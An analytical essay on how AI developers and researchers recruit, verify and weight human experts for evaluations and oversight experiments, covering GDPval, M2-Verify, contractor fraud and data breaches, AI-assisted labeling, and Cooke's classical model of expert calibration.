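Academics are the wrong people to judge most professional work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, industrial engineers and estate agents. OpenAI recruited professionals to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a finished product such as a legal memo or a spreadsheet.

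Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a résumé showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and those it chose averaged 14 years' experience.

These steps select for successful careers, which may not mean accurate judgement, so OpenAI also assessed the experts' work. Its researchers initially read every task, picked the people who consistently wrote good ones, and trained them as reviewers. The best reviewers became lead reviewers and chose other reviewers. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. One reviewer had to come from the same occupation and confirm that a colleague could do the task with the information provided.

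The weak point is the start of this chain, where AI researchers decided which nurses wrote good nursing tasks. They could recognise a clear and complete task, but would have found clinical errors harder to spot. The groups could also be small, since OpenAI required only five qualified people per occupation. With exactly five, each person would have had to contribute six tasks, so one person's habits would have shaped a fifth of the tasks for that occupation.

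For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the models' work with the human version without being told which was which, although a model's style sometimes revealed it. Each comparison took over an hour. With seven models, three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, this comes to 13,860 comparisons. At Mercor's advertised average of $95 an hour, the grading alone would cost at least $1.3 million.

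The graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues recorded a grade of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two grades as 1 minus the difference, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Agreement averaged 71%. Two graders choosing at random between 0 and 1 would average 50%, so 71% is closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

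Some of this must be a matter of taste, because graders considered style and layout as well as correctness. But when other experts re-rated GPT-5 work that had lost its comparison, they preferred it to the human's work in 23% of their ratings. A single professional's verdict on a GDPval task is therefore weak evidence, even after the screening.

It is also hard to tell how OpenAI found these people. Patwardhan and colleagues thank "vendor partners" without naming them or explaining what they did. If they were contractor firms, GDPval shows what such firms can provide when a client insists on strict screening.

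### Professional panels

Professional panels do some of this screening in advance. Sermo, for example, is an online community where doctors discuss cases and take paid surveys. It checks members' medical credentials when they join. A researcher chooses a speciality, a country and perhaps a minimum number of years in practice. The panel invites matching members, pays them and returns their answers, usually without names.

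Professional panels suit an oversight study that needs 50 cardiologists to spend ten minutes each judging whether an AI's advice is safe. Most of them will be practising doctors, who are scarce among people available for contract work at short notice. But panels exist mainly for market research, and a doctor who is used to short questionnaires may not want to spend an afternoon tracing a drug dose through the literature. Anonymity also makes it hard to ask a particular doctor to explain an odd answer.

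### What a degree filter establishes

Research platforms are cheaper. Prolific is a website where researchers pay people to take part in online studies. Participants fill in a profile that includes their education, and researchers can limit a study to people with certain answers.

In *M2-Verify*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this filter to find 92 people whom they call "verified domain experts". Their dataset has more than 469,000 scientific claims, each paired with a figure from a paper. AI models extracted the claims and made some of them false, for instance by moving a finding to a neighbouring part of the body. The participants checked a sample of the claims. They needed a graduate or doctoral degree in medicine, nursing or health sciences to check medical claims, and a graduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to check the others. All lived in the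 United States. They earned about $14 an hour, less than Mercor's Nova project paid people to tag videos.

Ansari and colleagues do not describe any check of participants' degrees. The filter establishes only that a person with a good record on Prolific has reported a degree in a very broad area. The average participant had about 2,500 approved submissions, which is evidence of conscientiousness but not of skill in radiology. That number also suggests that participants spend a lot of time on online studies, and at $14 an hour, few are likely to have been practising doctors.

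The filter also does little to ensure that an expert's speciality fits the item they are judging. One medical example is about whether two CT scans taken eight months apart show stable disease after chemotherapy. A radiologist could judge that, but someone with a master's degree in public health would also pass the filter. One physics figure concerns the simulation of an unstable star, and a participant with a civil engineering degree would have been eligible to assess it.

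The results suggest that the medical participants struggled. When two people judged the same claim without seeing the dataset's label, they agreed 79.6% of the time in general science and 65.4% in medicine. If each person is right with probability *p*, their errors are independent, and they choose only between "supported" and "refuted", they will agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 65.4% then implies that each is right about 78% of the time, and 79.6% implies about 88%. These figures are rough because the real task had a third option for claims a participant could not verify. Still, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored 77.5% on the medical test set, about the same as the estimated accuracy of the participants who were meant to check it.

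Ansari and colleagues then showed participants the labels and asked whether they were correct. Participants accepted 84.9% of the medical labels. Ansari and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the easier task, which is plausible, but people who are unsure also tend to accept the answer they are shown. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by including some deliberately wrong labels and counting how many of those participants accepted.

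Participants accepted 79.2% of the labels in general science. At that rate, they would not accept the labels on about 94,000 of the 453,311 general science claims. In some of those cases the label must be wrong, and in others the participant must be. It would take someone who knows the particular field to tell which.

A degree filter is still useful when the task needs general scientific literacy, such as reading values off a chart. It is also a good way to recruit the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment, who may need to be intelligent outsiders with a science degree in another field. Researchers who need reference answers in a speciality should test people found this way before accepting them.

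### Informed consent and ethics review

Ansari and colleagues had approval from an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people at an American university. Such boards check that a study treats participants fairly, protects their privacy and obtains their informed consent. They do not normally test whether participants are competent, so approval is not evidence that the labels are right.

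Whether a project needs review board approval often depends on the expert's role. In a sandwiching experiment, the overseers are research subjects because the researchers study their behavior. A chemist who checks reference answers may count as hired help, and a private company may have no review board. FrontierMath shows why hired experts should also be asked for informed consent. Its mathematicians signed agreements to protect the problems, but many did not know who would own them.

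Before experts begin, researchers should tell them who is paying, who will own the work, which developers will see their answers, whether anyone may train models on those answers, and what the experts can say publicly. None of this requires revealing which model produced an output, so graders can still work blind. If a new funder later asks for access, the researchers should ask the experts again. Experts can leave a study at any time, but removing their work from a model already trained on it is very hard.

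### Comparing the channels

The ratings below are rough, and a project can combine channels. For example, a researcher could find a trusted chemist through a colleague, have that chemist grade paid trial tasks completed by candidates from a freelance market, and hire a specialist for the questions the others disagree on.

| Channel | Cost | Speed | Depth of expertise | Independence from the developer | Traceability |
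| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor firm | High: experts' pay plus a margin | Fast, even for hundreds of people | Mixed, from generalists to rare specialists | Low if the developer is the client | The firm has the records, and the contract decides who sees them |
| Freelance market | Medium: pay, a fee and the researcher's time | Days to weeks for a dozen people | As good as the researcher's vetting | High if the researcher has independent funding | Good, if profiles are honest |
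| Personal and departmental networks | Low, sometimes only co-authorship | Fast for a few people, then supply runs out | High where the right specialist is available | Usually high, though experts may defer to the researcher | Very good |
| Commissioned specialists | High per item: $300 to $7,500 for a FrontierMath problem | Months | Highest | Depends on who pays for and owns the work | Good if the project records who wrote and checked each item |
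| Professional panel | High per hour | Days for short questionnaires | Checked credentials, but little time per item | Usually high | The panel knows the names, and the researcher usually does not |
| Research platform with a degree filter | Low: about $14 an hour in M2-Verify | Hours to days | Low: a self-reported degree in a broad area | Usually high | An account code for each person, with no proof of the degree |

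## Confirming identity, credentials and authorship

An account code shows which account submitted a label, but not who was using the account. A researcher who wants to report that a chemist checked an answer has to confirm that the person is the one named, holds the credential, and did the work. Each of these needs its own checks, because an applicant can pass one and fail the other two.

Fortune (2025) describes a scheme that has placed North Korean IT workers in jobs since about 2018. Members whom their recruit, Raney, knew as "the Bens" wanted Raney to attend the video meetings and provide a real identity for the background checks, while they did nearly all the work. They also wrote a false biography claiming that Raney had developed software for tracking ambulances.

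### Is this the person named?

Most firms begin by using software to compare a photo of the applicant's passport or driving licence with a picture from their webcam. They then run a liveness test, which may involve asking the applicant to turn their head, to check that the camera is filming a living person and not a printed photo, a recording or a computer-generated face. Passing both checks shows that a live person whose face matches the document was present that day, but the document may still be forged, and someone else may log in later.

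Forged documents can defeat the comparison. Fortune (2026) reports that a federal judge sentenced Kejia "Tony" Wang of New Jersey to nine years in prison for running a network that placed North Korean IT workers at more than 100 American companies. Over three years the network stole the identities of more than 80 Americans and made California driving licences that combined their details with photos of the North Korean workers. The worker's face on camera matched the licence, and a background check on the name would turn up a real American's history. To catch the forgery, an employer would have had to compare the photo with the licensing authority's copy, which most private companies can't see.

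Checks on location and bank details can fail too. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, these workers can't use the addresses or bank accounts attached to a stolen identity, and connecting from overseas would look suspicious. They therefore rely on a "facilitator" in the country where they claim to live. One facilitator, Christina Chapman, assisted with hundreds of jobs.

A group trying to infiltrate companies can succeed even if almost all of its job applications fail. The security company Nisos (2026) investigated one North Korea-linked cell that sent more than 166,000 applications to American companies and received 76 job offers, or about one for every 2,200 applications.

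Expert contracting offers much of what attracts these groups, with remote work, good pay and many interviews conducted by software. Several people told Forbes that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to get past the company's identity checks and work for it. These suspicions don't establish how many operatives there were or what they worked on. If they are correct, the method was the same one that worked at more than 100 other companies.

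Impostors have also reached the expert networks that sell investors phone calls with people who know an industry well. In *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, 2026), the chief executive of one such network, GLG, says investors want to speak to "anybody who knows anything about AI", and this demand has attracted impostors. The networks are adding extra screening and identity checks that include questions meant to trip up AI avatars. Investors talk to the expert directly and may notice that something is wrong, whereas an AI developer who buys labels through a contractor firm usually never hears the expert speak.

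Editors who commission freelance journalists have had to improvise similar checks. Looi (2026), in *The age of impersonators and AI*, reports hearing that the journal *Science* now insists on a video call with every journalist, after it published an impersonator known as "Fake Caroline". Other editors told Looi about asking people to touch their face and show the back of their monitor, in case an AI filter was altering the picture. A hand in front of the face can disrupt a poor filter, but this check may not work for long because filters improve. Looi's team planned to contact journalists through a second channel besides email. That works even against a perfect filter, provided the editor finds the phone number independently of the applicant.

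### Does that person hold the credential?

A registry lookup takes minutes and usually costs little. The difficulty is in knowing what the result means.

| Check | What it proves | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degree registry or university registrar | Somebody with that name earned that degree | Some countries have no central registry, and people share names |
| Licence lookup with a medical board or bar association | Somebody with that name may practise now | Many registers are public, so an impostor can copy a real doctor's name and number |
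| Institutional email address | The applicant controls a mailbox at that institution | Students, administrators and sometimes former students have one too |
| ORCID, a free identifier that links researchers to their papers | The applicant controls that record, if they log in to prove it | Anyone can open a record and add papers to it |
| Publications | Somebody with that name has worked on the subject | The applicant may be a namesake, or a co-author who did a different part of the work |
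| References | Somebody will vouch for the applicant | The referee may be an accomplice |

According to an AI Incident Database entry, members of North Korean teams gave one another fake references, and some applicants used AI to pass coding tests and video interviews.

Most of these checks can confirm that a Dr Smith has a doctorate in chemistry, but not that the applicant is Dr Smith. Someone who steals a medical doctor's identity will pass every licence lookup, because the licence is genuine. A researcher can catch many impostors by asking the real expert whether they applied, using contact details the impostor is unlikely to control, such as the email address on an academic's recent paper or the switchboard of a doctor's hospital. This works less well for people who have retired, changed jobs or spent their careers in industry, who may have no public contact details.

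These checks don't help if the person responsible for hiring wants to let someone in. A former employee told Gazetteer SF that the Mercor manager who enlisted relatives as "experts" was 23 and ran a project for Anthropic that required PhD-level computer science. The employee said the manager's father was the only computer science expert the manager knew and did most of the project. An identity check would have found nothing wrong, because the father was who he said he was. He may even have done the work well, but his son had judged him qualified while also sending him money.

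Mercor had no payroll system that could pay contractors daily, so the manager often paid them through Venmo, a payment app, and logged the money as "special bonuses". The former employee called this an open secret. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said the co-founders did not know about it. Hagberg also told Forbes that Mercor had recovered the fraudulent payments and that customers had lost no money, but this does not show whether Anthropic got the PhD-level expertise it had ordered.

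The scheme came to light in late December 2025, when someone noticed that Mercor was paying contractors more than it billed to Anthropic. Credential checks had not exposed the relatives, so the arrangement might have lasted longer if the manager had kept the payments within budget. A simple safeguard is to have someone outside the project approve each expert. A client can also ask for a sample of the credentials and look them up itself.

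### Did that person do the work?

A genuine expert can pass every check described so far and then hand the work to someone else. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates people who buy, sell and rent accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contractors. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Spain or the United States earns much more than one in Kenya or India. Verified accounts from higher-paying countries are therefore valuable to people who live elsewhere.

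To open an account, a worker gives a name, address and phone number, confirms the number, and supplies identity and tax documents. The reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members under a false name, with a Spanish phone number. "Felix", a member with a Kenyan number, offered to open an Outlier account under the reporters' false name. He connected through a residential proxy, which routes traffic through a home internet connection, so that he appeared to be in Spain. Outlier looks for ordinary VPNs, which also disguise a user's location but use IP addresses that are easier to recognise. The reporters received the confirmation code on the Spanish phone and stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document.

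They also tried to buy a finished account. They paid $70, then another $30 for a "fraud extension", and the seller demanded $50 more. They never received the account, so some sellers in this market evidently defraud their buyers.

The reporters also posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings to whoever did the tasks. Six people in Kenya responded. One, "Victor", claimed skills in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and showed a Canadian account whose owner let him keep half the earnings. "Jonathan", who specialised in mathematical problems, had used an Italian account. "Mugo" offered a team for mathematics, physics and chemistry, but complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

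The reporters never saw Outlier approve a false account, and the workers' claims rest on screenshots and chat messages from people who wanted the job. But several workers separately described the same method. If Mugo's complaint is true, Outlier does catch many of these accounts, and an American student who works for Outlier in Germany told the reporters that it had begun banning far more people. When AlgorithmWatch asked whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks, Outlier did not answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection" to find suspicious accounts, which it then investigates.

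The client can't tell whether Jonathan is a good mathematician, because the credential on file belongs to someone else. He may be an excellent one. A low local wage isn't evidence of poor mathematics, and some people who rent accounts probably produce better labels than the owners would. A team with many accounts also undermines the use of several validators, because three matching answers from three accounts may come from one person. AlgorithmWatch found Prolific accounts for sale too, which is another reason to be cautious about degrees that Prolific participants report.

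### Contractors who use AI

Contractors may also use AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, such projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. All three interviewees said that reviewers, who check other contractors' work, may not use AI. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using it, and one of them said this happens "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another contractor admitted using AI, saying they had needed "a little boost" and took no joy in the job. They shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

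Many of these contractors rate everyday ChatGPT conversations for faults such as flattery, so Cox's account is not direct evidence about chemists or surgeons. But two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which also supplies specialists, and specialists have at least as much reason to cut corners when a task is long and the time target is short.

Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Confirming AI use is difficult, and one of the internal documents forbids reviewers to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because "they are not reliable". Reviewers look instead for repeated words, frequent dashes and suspiciously quick work, and are told to judge the overall pattern. These signs catch careless contractors, but not one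 who rewrites a chatbot's answer in plain prose and waits twenty minutes before submitting it.

Process logs are harder to fake. They contain saved drafts, edits, timestamps and sometimes screenshots that show how an answer was produced. A good log shows that somebody spent two hours on a derivation, made an error halfway through and corrected it. But a contractor can read an answer from a phone and type it in slowly, with a few false starts. Logs also give a false picture of honest experts who work on paper, as Mercor's monitoring software does.

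A reviewer can ask follow-up questions to check whether the expert understands the answer, which logs and writing style can't show. For the phthalocyanine question, the reviewer could call the chemist who explained the effect of potassium ions and ask what lithium ions would do, and what result would change the chemist's mind. Someone who pasted in the explanation will probably struggle, but someone who used a model and checked its answer thoroughly may do well. The second case is a less serious failure, since a chemist has at least read the answer critically. The reviewer has to know enough chemistry to judge the replies, and has to ask the questions live, because a contractor can pass written questions to the same chatbot.

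Researchers can follow up on a random sample of labels instead of every one. If a contractor has copied 20 labels and the researcher asks about one label in ten, the chance of asking about at least one copied label is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Random selection also gives experts no reason to feel accused when they get a call.

The surest way to confirm identity and authorship is to put experts in a room together, as Epoch AI did in Berkeley. Colleagues recognise one another and can see who is writing. Few projects can do this for thousands of labels, but a team might manage it for the small set of reference answers that matter most.

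Proof that a contractor did their own work doesn't show that they tried to do it well. A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose between responses at random or deliberately picked the worst, hoping to sabotage the models. An authorship check wouldn't have caught this person, who did their own work, but seed questions might have, because they measure accuracy directly.

### A model's label is not an independent check on a model

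When contractors copy from AI, they create a problem for oversight from the first copied label. The usual worry is less immediate: "model collapse", in which models get worse as they train on other models' output. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) cites research in *Nature* which found that indiscriminate training on such output can make models lose information about the original data.

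Suppose a model answers 70% of a question set correctly, and the experts who label the set would get every question right on their own. If they paste in the model's answers for a fifth of the questions, the model will score 100% on that fifth, because it is marked against its own answers. It will still score 70% on the rest, so its overall score rises to 76%. If the experts had instead copied from a model that was right only half the time, that model would also score 100% on the copied fifth, so those questions don't measure the accuracy of the model that was copied.

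If experts in a sandwiching experiment copy their labels from the model, non-experts who catch the model's mistakes will be marked wrong. The same happens when experts and models share a misconception. Adding a second validator who consults the same model doesn't help, because the two validators will agree perfectly and their agreement will look like strong evidence that the labels are correct. Using a different model helps only on questions where the two models make different mistakes.

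An oversight experiment needs labels that can reveal where the model is wrong, and a label copied from that model can never do this, however accurate the model is. Copied labels are less of a problem if a developer only wants accurate training data, in which case it may not care who wrote the answers. For many questions with short answers, a copied label is probably better than an expert's own, because the strongest models of late 2026 outscore specialists on them.

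For work like checking a reference answer against the literature, a chemist might reasonably use AI to search for papers. If AI is banned entirely and experts routinely break the ban, the researcher can't tell which labels are independent. It may be better to let experts use specific tools for specific purposes, require them to record each use, and ask them to commit to their own verdict before they see any model's. The researcher can then score the model with and without the AI-assisted labels and see whether the result changes.

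### How many false experts get through

No check is perfect, and the number of false experts who get through depends on how many apply. Suppose that the checks pass 95% of genuine applicants and 10% of false ones. If a fraction *f* of applicants are false, then the false share of those admitted is 0.10*f* / (0.10*f* + 0.95(1 − *f*)). For 1,000 applicants, this gives:

| False applicants | Genuine experts admitted | False experts admitted | False share of those admitted |
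| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 (5%) | about 903 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 300 (30%) | 665 | 30 | 4.3% |

The checks are equally good in both rows, so clients of a firm that advertises that it stops 90% of impostors also need some idea of *f*. This is hard to measure because successful impostors go undetected. It is presumably close to zero when a researcher hires a colleague down the corridor. It is likely to be much higher for a well-paid remote job that anyone can find online, and it rises when a field becomes fashionable, as the investors' networks discovered.

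The 10% figure also applies to a single attempt. An honest chemist applies once, while an account seller can try again under a new name. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one account through.

A second check is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the first, such as a call to the hospital switchboard or a live conversation about the work. If it also passes 95% of genuine and 10% of false applicants, and its errors are independent of the first's, the false share in the 30% case falls from 4.3% to about 0.5%. But errors are often correlated. Someone who gets past the document check with a stolen identity will also pass a licence lookup, because the stolen licence is real. If every false applicant who gets past the first check also gets past the second, the second removes only genuine experts, and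 the false share rises to 4.5%.

False accounts can also produce a much larger share of the labels than their share of the accounts. Most experts do this work part-time, but a team can take turns on one false account all day. If each of the 30 false accounts produces five times as many labels as a genuine one, together they will produce 18% of the labels. Researchers can easily limit this by capping the number of items each account may do.

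### What verification costs honest experts

In the 5% case, the checks reject 45 false applicants and about 48 genuine ones, so slightly more than half of those rejected are genuine. Some of the genuine applicants will have changed their names or trained in countries whose universities are slow to confirm degrees. Rejecting them matters most in small fields, where they might be among the few people able to judge the AI's output.

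An honest expert may also find it hard to contest a suspicion of AI use. The internal guidance that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect someone, since "it is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for". This makes sense for catching cheats, but an honest expert who works fast and often uses dashes can't answer an accusation they haven't heard. A firm could keep its methods secret and still offer the accused a short live task.

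Identity checks also require experts to hand over the data an impostor needs, and in March 2026 someone stole such data from Mercor. According to Nolan, a hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials from companies that installed it, and Mercor was one of thousands affected. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, states that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data.

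The scale of the Mercor breach is in dispute. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes. *Mercor Data Breach*, by the law firm Hausfeld, summarises a complaint that lists the stolen data as about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including Social Security numbers, 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. Mercor (2026) said in June, after its investigation, that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. It did not say how many people were in that subset. One per cent would be about 50,000 people, roughly as many as Forbes says Mercor has ever recruited.

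Mercor emailed experts about the incident in early April and sent individual notices on 25 and 26 June, three months after the intrusion began. It offered those affected two years of free credit monitoring and listed new security measures, including round-the-clock monitoring and regular changes of its access keys. Credit monitoring can warn a chemist about a loan application made in their name, but probably not about an application to label chemistry data. The chemist also can't replace stolen facial data as they would a stolen password.

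At least seven class actions followed within weeks, as Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. The data allegedly exposed included facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers, which Mercor had collected through its interviews and monitoring. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that plaintiffs also accuse the company of using interview recordings to train AI without adequate disclosure. Mercor denies the allegations, calls them speculative and says it complies with the law. Meta said it had stopped working with Mercor after a security review, while Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it.

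A breach like this can make the next round of verification less reliable. Biometric Update reports that Ben Colman, chief executive of Reality Defender, told his LinkedIn followers that Mercor had given criminals "the keys to creating deepfakes of countless people". Colman's company sells deepfake detection, so he has an interest in raising the alarm, but his reasoning is sound. A thief with a specialist's résumé, identity document and recorded interview has the material to imitate that person's face and voice and to pass the licence lookup. More applicants may then be impostors, and the checks may stop fewer of them.

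Paying a specialist company to check documents moves the risk of a data breach to that company. Abdullahi (2026), in *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach*, reports that people have filed four would-be class actions against the identity-checking company. The operators of a dark web service had said they held over 153 million driving licence records from the United States and Canada.

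The best way to protect experts' personal data is to keep less of it. A researcher who hires twenty experts can look at each passport during a video call, write down who checked it and when, and keep no copy. Degree and licence lookups need only a similar short record. A firm with thousands of contractors can't do every check by hand, but it can delete interview recordings and document scans once it has made a decision, unless the law requires it to keep them. Deleting some records makes later investigation harder, since a firm that suspects someone else has taken over an account will want the original photo for comparison. It can ask for a fresh document and a live call instead, which takes an honest expert a few minutes.

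## Whether credentials predict sound judgement

An expert with a genuine PhD who does all the work personally can still be wrong. A degree shows that someone once met a university's standard, which may be a poor predictor of how often they judge an AI's answers correctly.

### Reputation and accuracy

Burgman and colleagues compared professionals' reputations with their answers to factual questions in six workshops of 13 to 25 people each. Participants rated themselves and one another, and answered the questions before and after discussing them.

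Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Within each workshop, people's ratings of themselves correlated with their peers' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, even where most participants were strangers. People with more years of experience got higher ratings in all six workshops. But these ratings did not significantly predict accuracy.

That failure is weaker evidence against credentials than it sounds. In a group of 20, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant, so a modest link could easily have gone undetected. In nine of the twelve comparisons (six workshops, before and after discussion), higher-rated people were somewhat closer to the truth. Weighted by group size, the average correlation was about 0.18 in both rounds, which accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy. A test of five to ten questions also measures accuracy poorly, which makes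 any real link look weaker. Professionals with better reputations are probably slightly more accurate on average, but reputation can't identify the best judge in a group of them.

*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar result from 58 people who predicted events on the Great Barrier Reef. Some individuals beat their group's combined estimate, but nobody could have picked them out by their credentials.

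These studies mostly compare qualified people with one another. In two of Burgman and colleagues' workshops, every participant had a relevant postgraduate qualification, so having one couldn't explain who did better. Credentials may be more useful for separating experts from novices. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment that tested teachers at a technical training institution against their students, and the scores reflected the teachers' greater expertise.

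Experience also improves judgement more in jobs where people soon find out whether they were right, such as weather forecasting. An expert who labels AI outputs for a contractor firm may never find out whether a label was right, so years of this work may not make their labels more accurate.

### Cooke's classical model

A researcher who can't rely on reputation can test the experts instead. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, called the classical model, in the late 1980s. It uses seed questions, whose answers the researcher knows or will soon know but the expert doesn't. Analysts have applied it to nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food poisoning.

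For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers. The truth should have a 5% chance of being below the low number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the high one. These numbers divide the scale into four bins. If the expert judges their own uncertainty well, the four bins will contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers to the seed questions.

The calibration score measures how far the actual shares are from these. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get results at least this far off by chance, so 1 is the best score and a score near 0 is very bad. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. If *s*ₖ is the share of *N* true answers that fall in bin *k*, and *p*ₖ is the expected share, the mismatch is

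*T* = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)

and a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts *T* into the score.

The information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question it is Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ), where *r*ₖ is the fraction of the plausible scale that bin *k* covers. The expert's score is the average over all questions, and an expert who spreads their probability evenly over the scale scores zero. An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration multiplied by their information score, and is zero if their calibration is below a chosen cut-off.

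Suppose three chemists each predict the yields of 20 unpublished reactions on a scale from 0 to 100%. To keep the arithmetic simple, each chemist gives the same range for every reaction, centred on 50%.

| | Chemist A | Chemist B | Chemist C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low to high number | 40–60% | 30–70% | 10–90% |
| True answers in each bin | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0, 10, 10, 0 |
| Calibration | 0.006 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
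| Information | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Calibration × information | 0.007 | 0.54 | 0.009 |
| Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Chemist A sounds the most knowledgeable, but eight of the 20 true yields fall outside their ranges, when only two should. Chemist C's ranges always contain the true yield because they cover most of the scale. Chemist B gets nearly all the weight.

The model doesn't directly reward an accurate best guess. Hemming and colleagues point out that an expert whose middle estimate was exactly right on nine questions out of ten could fail the calibration test, because the model counts all nine true values as falling on the same side of the expert's estimates.

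### Does performance weighting work?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports the largest set of results, covering 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. Organisers had vetted the experts' credentials before putting them on a panel, yet about three-quarters had calibration scores below 0.05.

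To check whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts with a random mix of real people's answers. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration would beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20, which means some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

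Cooke and colleagues then set each panel's weights using about 80% of its seed questions and tested them on the rest. Panels weighted this way outscored equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. They scored higher because they gave narrower ranges, even though their calibration was slightly worse on average (0.43 compared with 0.54).

Much of the improvement in best guesses came from asking experts how uncertain they were. In one American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle estimates averaged 533, but the true number was 200. Combining their full ranges gave a best guess close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, averaging the middle estimates produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as combining full ranges with performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining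 them with equal weights. Performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights.

Earlier results made the method look better than it is. Weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 44 of 45 early studies, but the analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that weighted panels won in 32 of 33 studies on this kind of test, and in 26 of 33 when some questions were held back for scoring. Other researchers had earlier tried leaving out one question at a time. One found that weighted panels did better in nine of 14 studies, which could be chance, and another pair found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in a larger one. Cooke argues that this test is unfair because leaving out a question raises the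 weight of experts who got it wrong. Cooke co-wrote much of the favourable evidence, but has published the data for others to check.

Weighting also seems to help less when conditions are poor. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports on a World Health Organization study in which 72 experts, all new to the method, answered questions remotely. Only four had calibration scores above 0.05. Weighted panels did better than unweighted ones in only 69% of 112 cases, even though the analysts scored them on the same questions that set the weights. Experts who gave narrower ranges also tended to be less well calibrated, so giving more weight to confident experts could make the result worse.

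The number of seed questions is another problem. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Related questions make this worse. If all 20 reactions in the example used the same faulty batch of catalyst, every chemist would overestimate the yields. Calleo found that in three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with related questions, the standard test failed up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have failed 5%.

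Small tests are also unreliable when experts only mark AI answers right or wrong. Suppose a researcher wants experts who are right 90% of the time and requires 18 correct judgements out of 20. About a third of experts with that accuracy would fail, and about a fifth of those who are right only 80% of the time would pass. With 100 seed questions and a pass mark of 86, both error rates fall below 10%.

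### DeepFact

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested credentialed experts on research reports that AI systems had written by searching and combining published papers. The experts had to decide whether the literature supported individual sentences, contradicted them or was inconclusive.

The researchers recruited PhD students through universities, in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each had published as a first author and reviewed papers in their area. Each student wrote six questions about their own speciality, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only about five experts.

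Huang and colleagues wanted people who were still reading the latest papers. In their pilot, more senior researchers, such as faculty, "were often less attuned to fine-grained details despite strong broad expertise". They give no figures for this observation, and it may not apply elsewhere. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of how texts express opinions, a language model outperformed linguists in training but only matched a senior researcher, which suggests seniority helped with that task.

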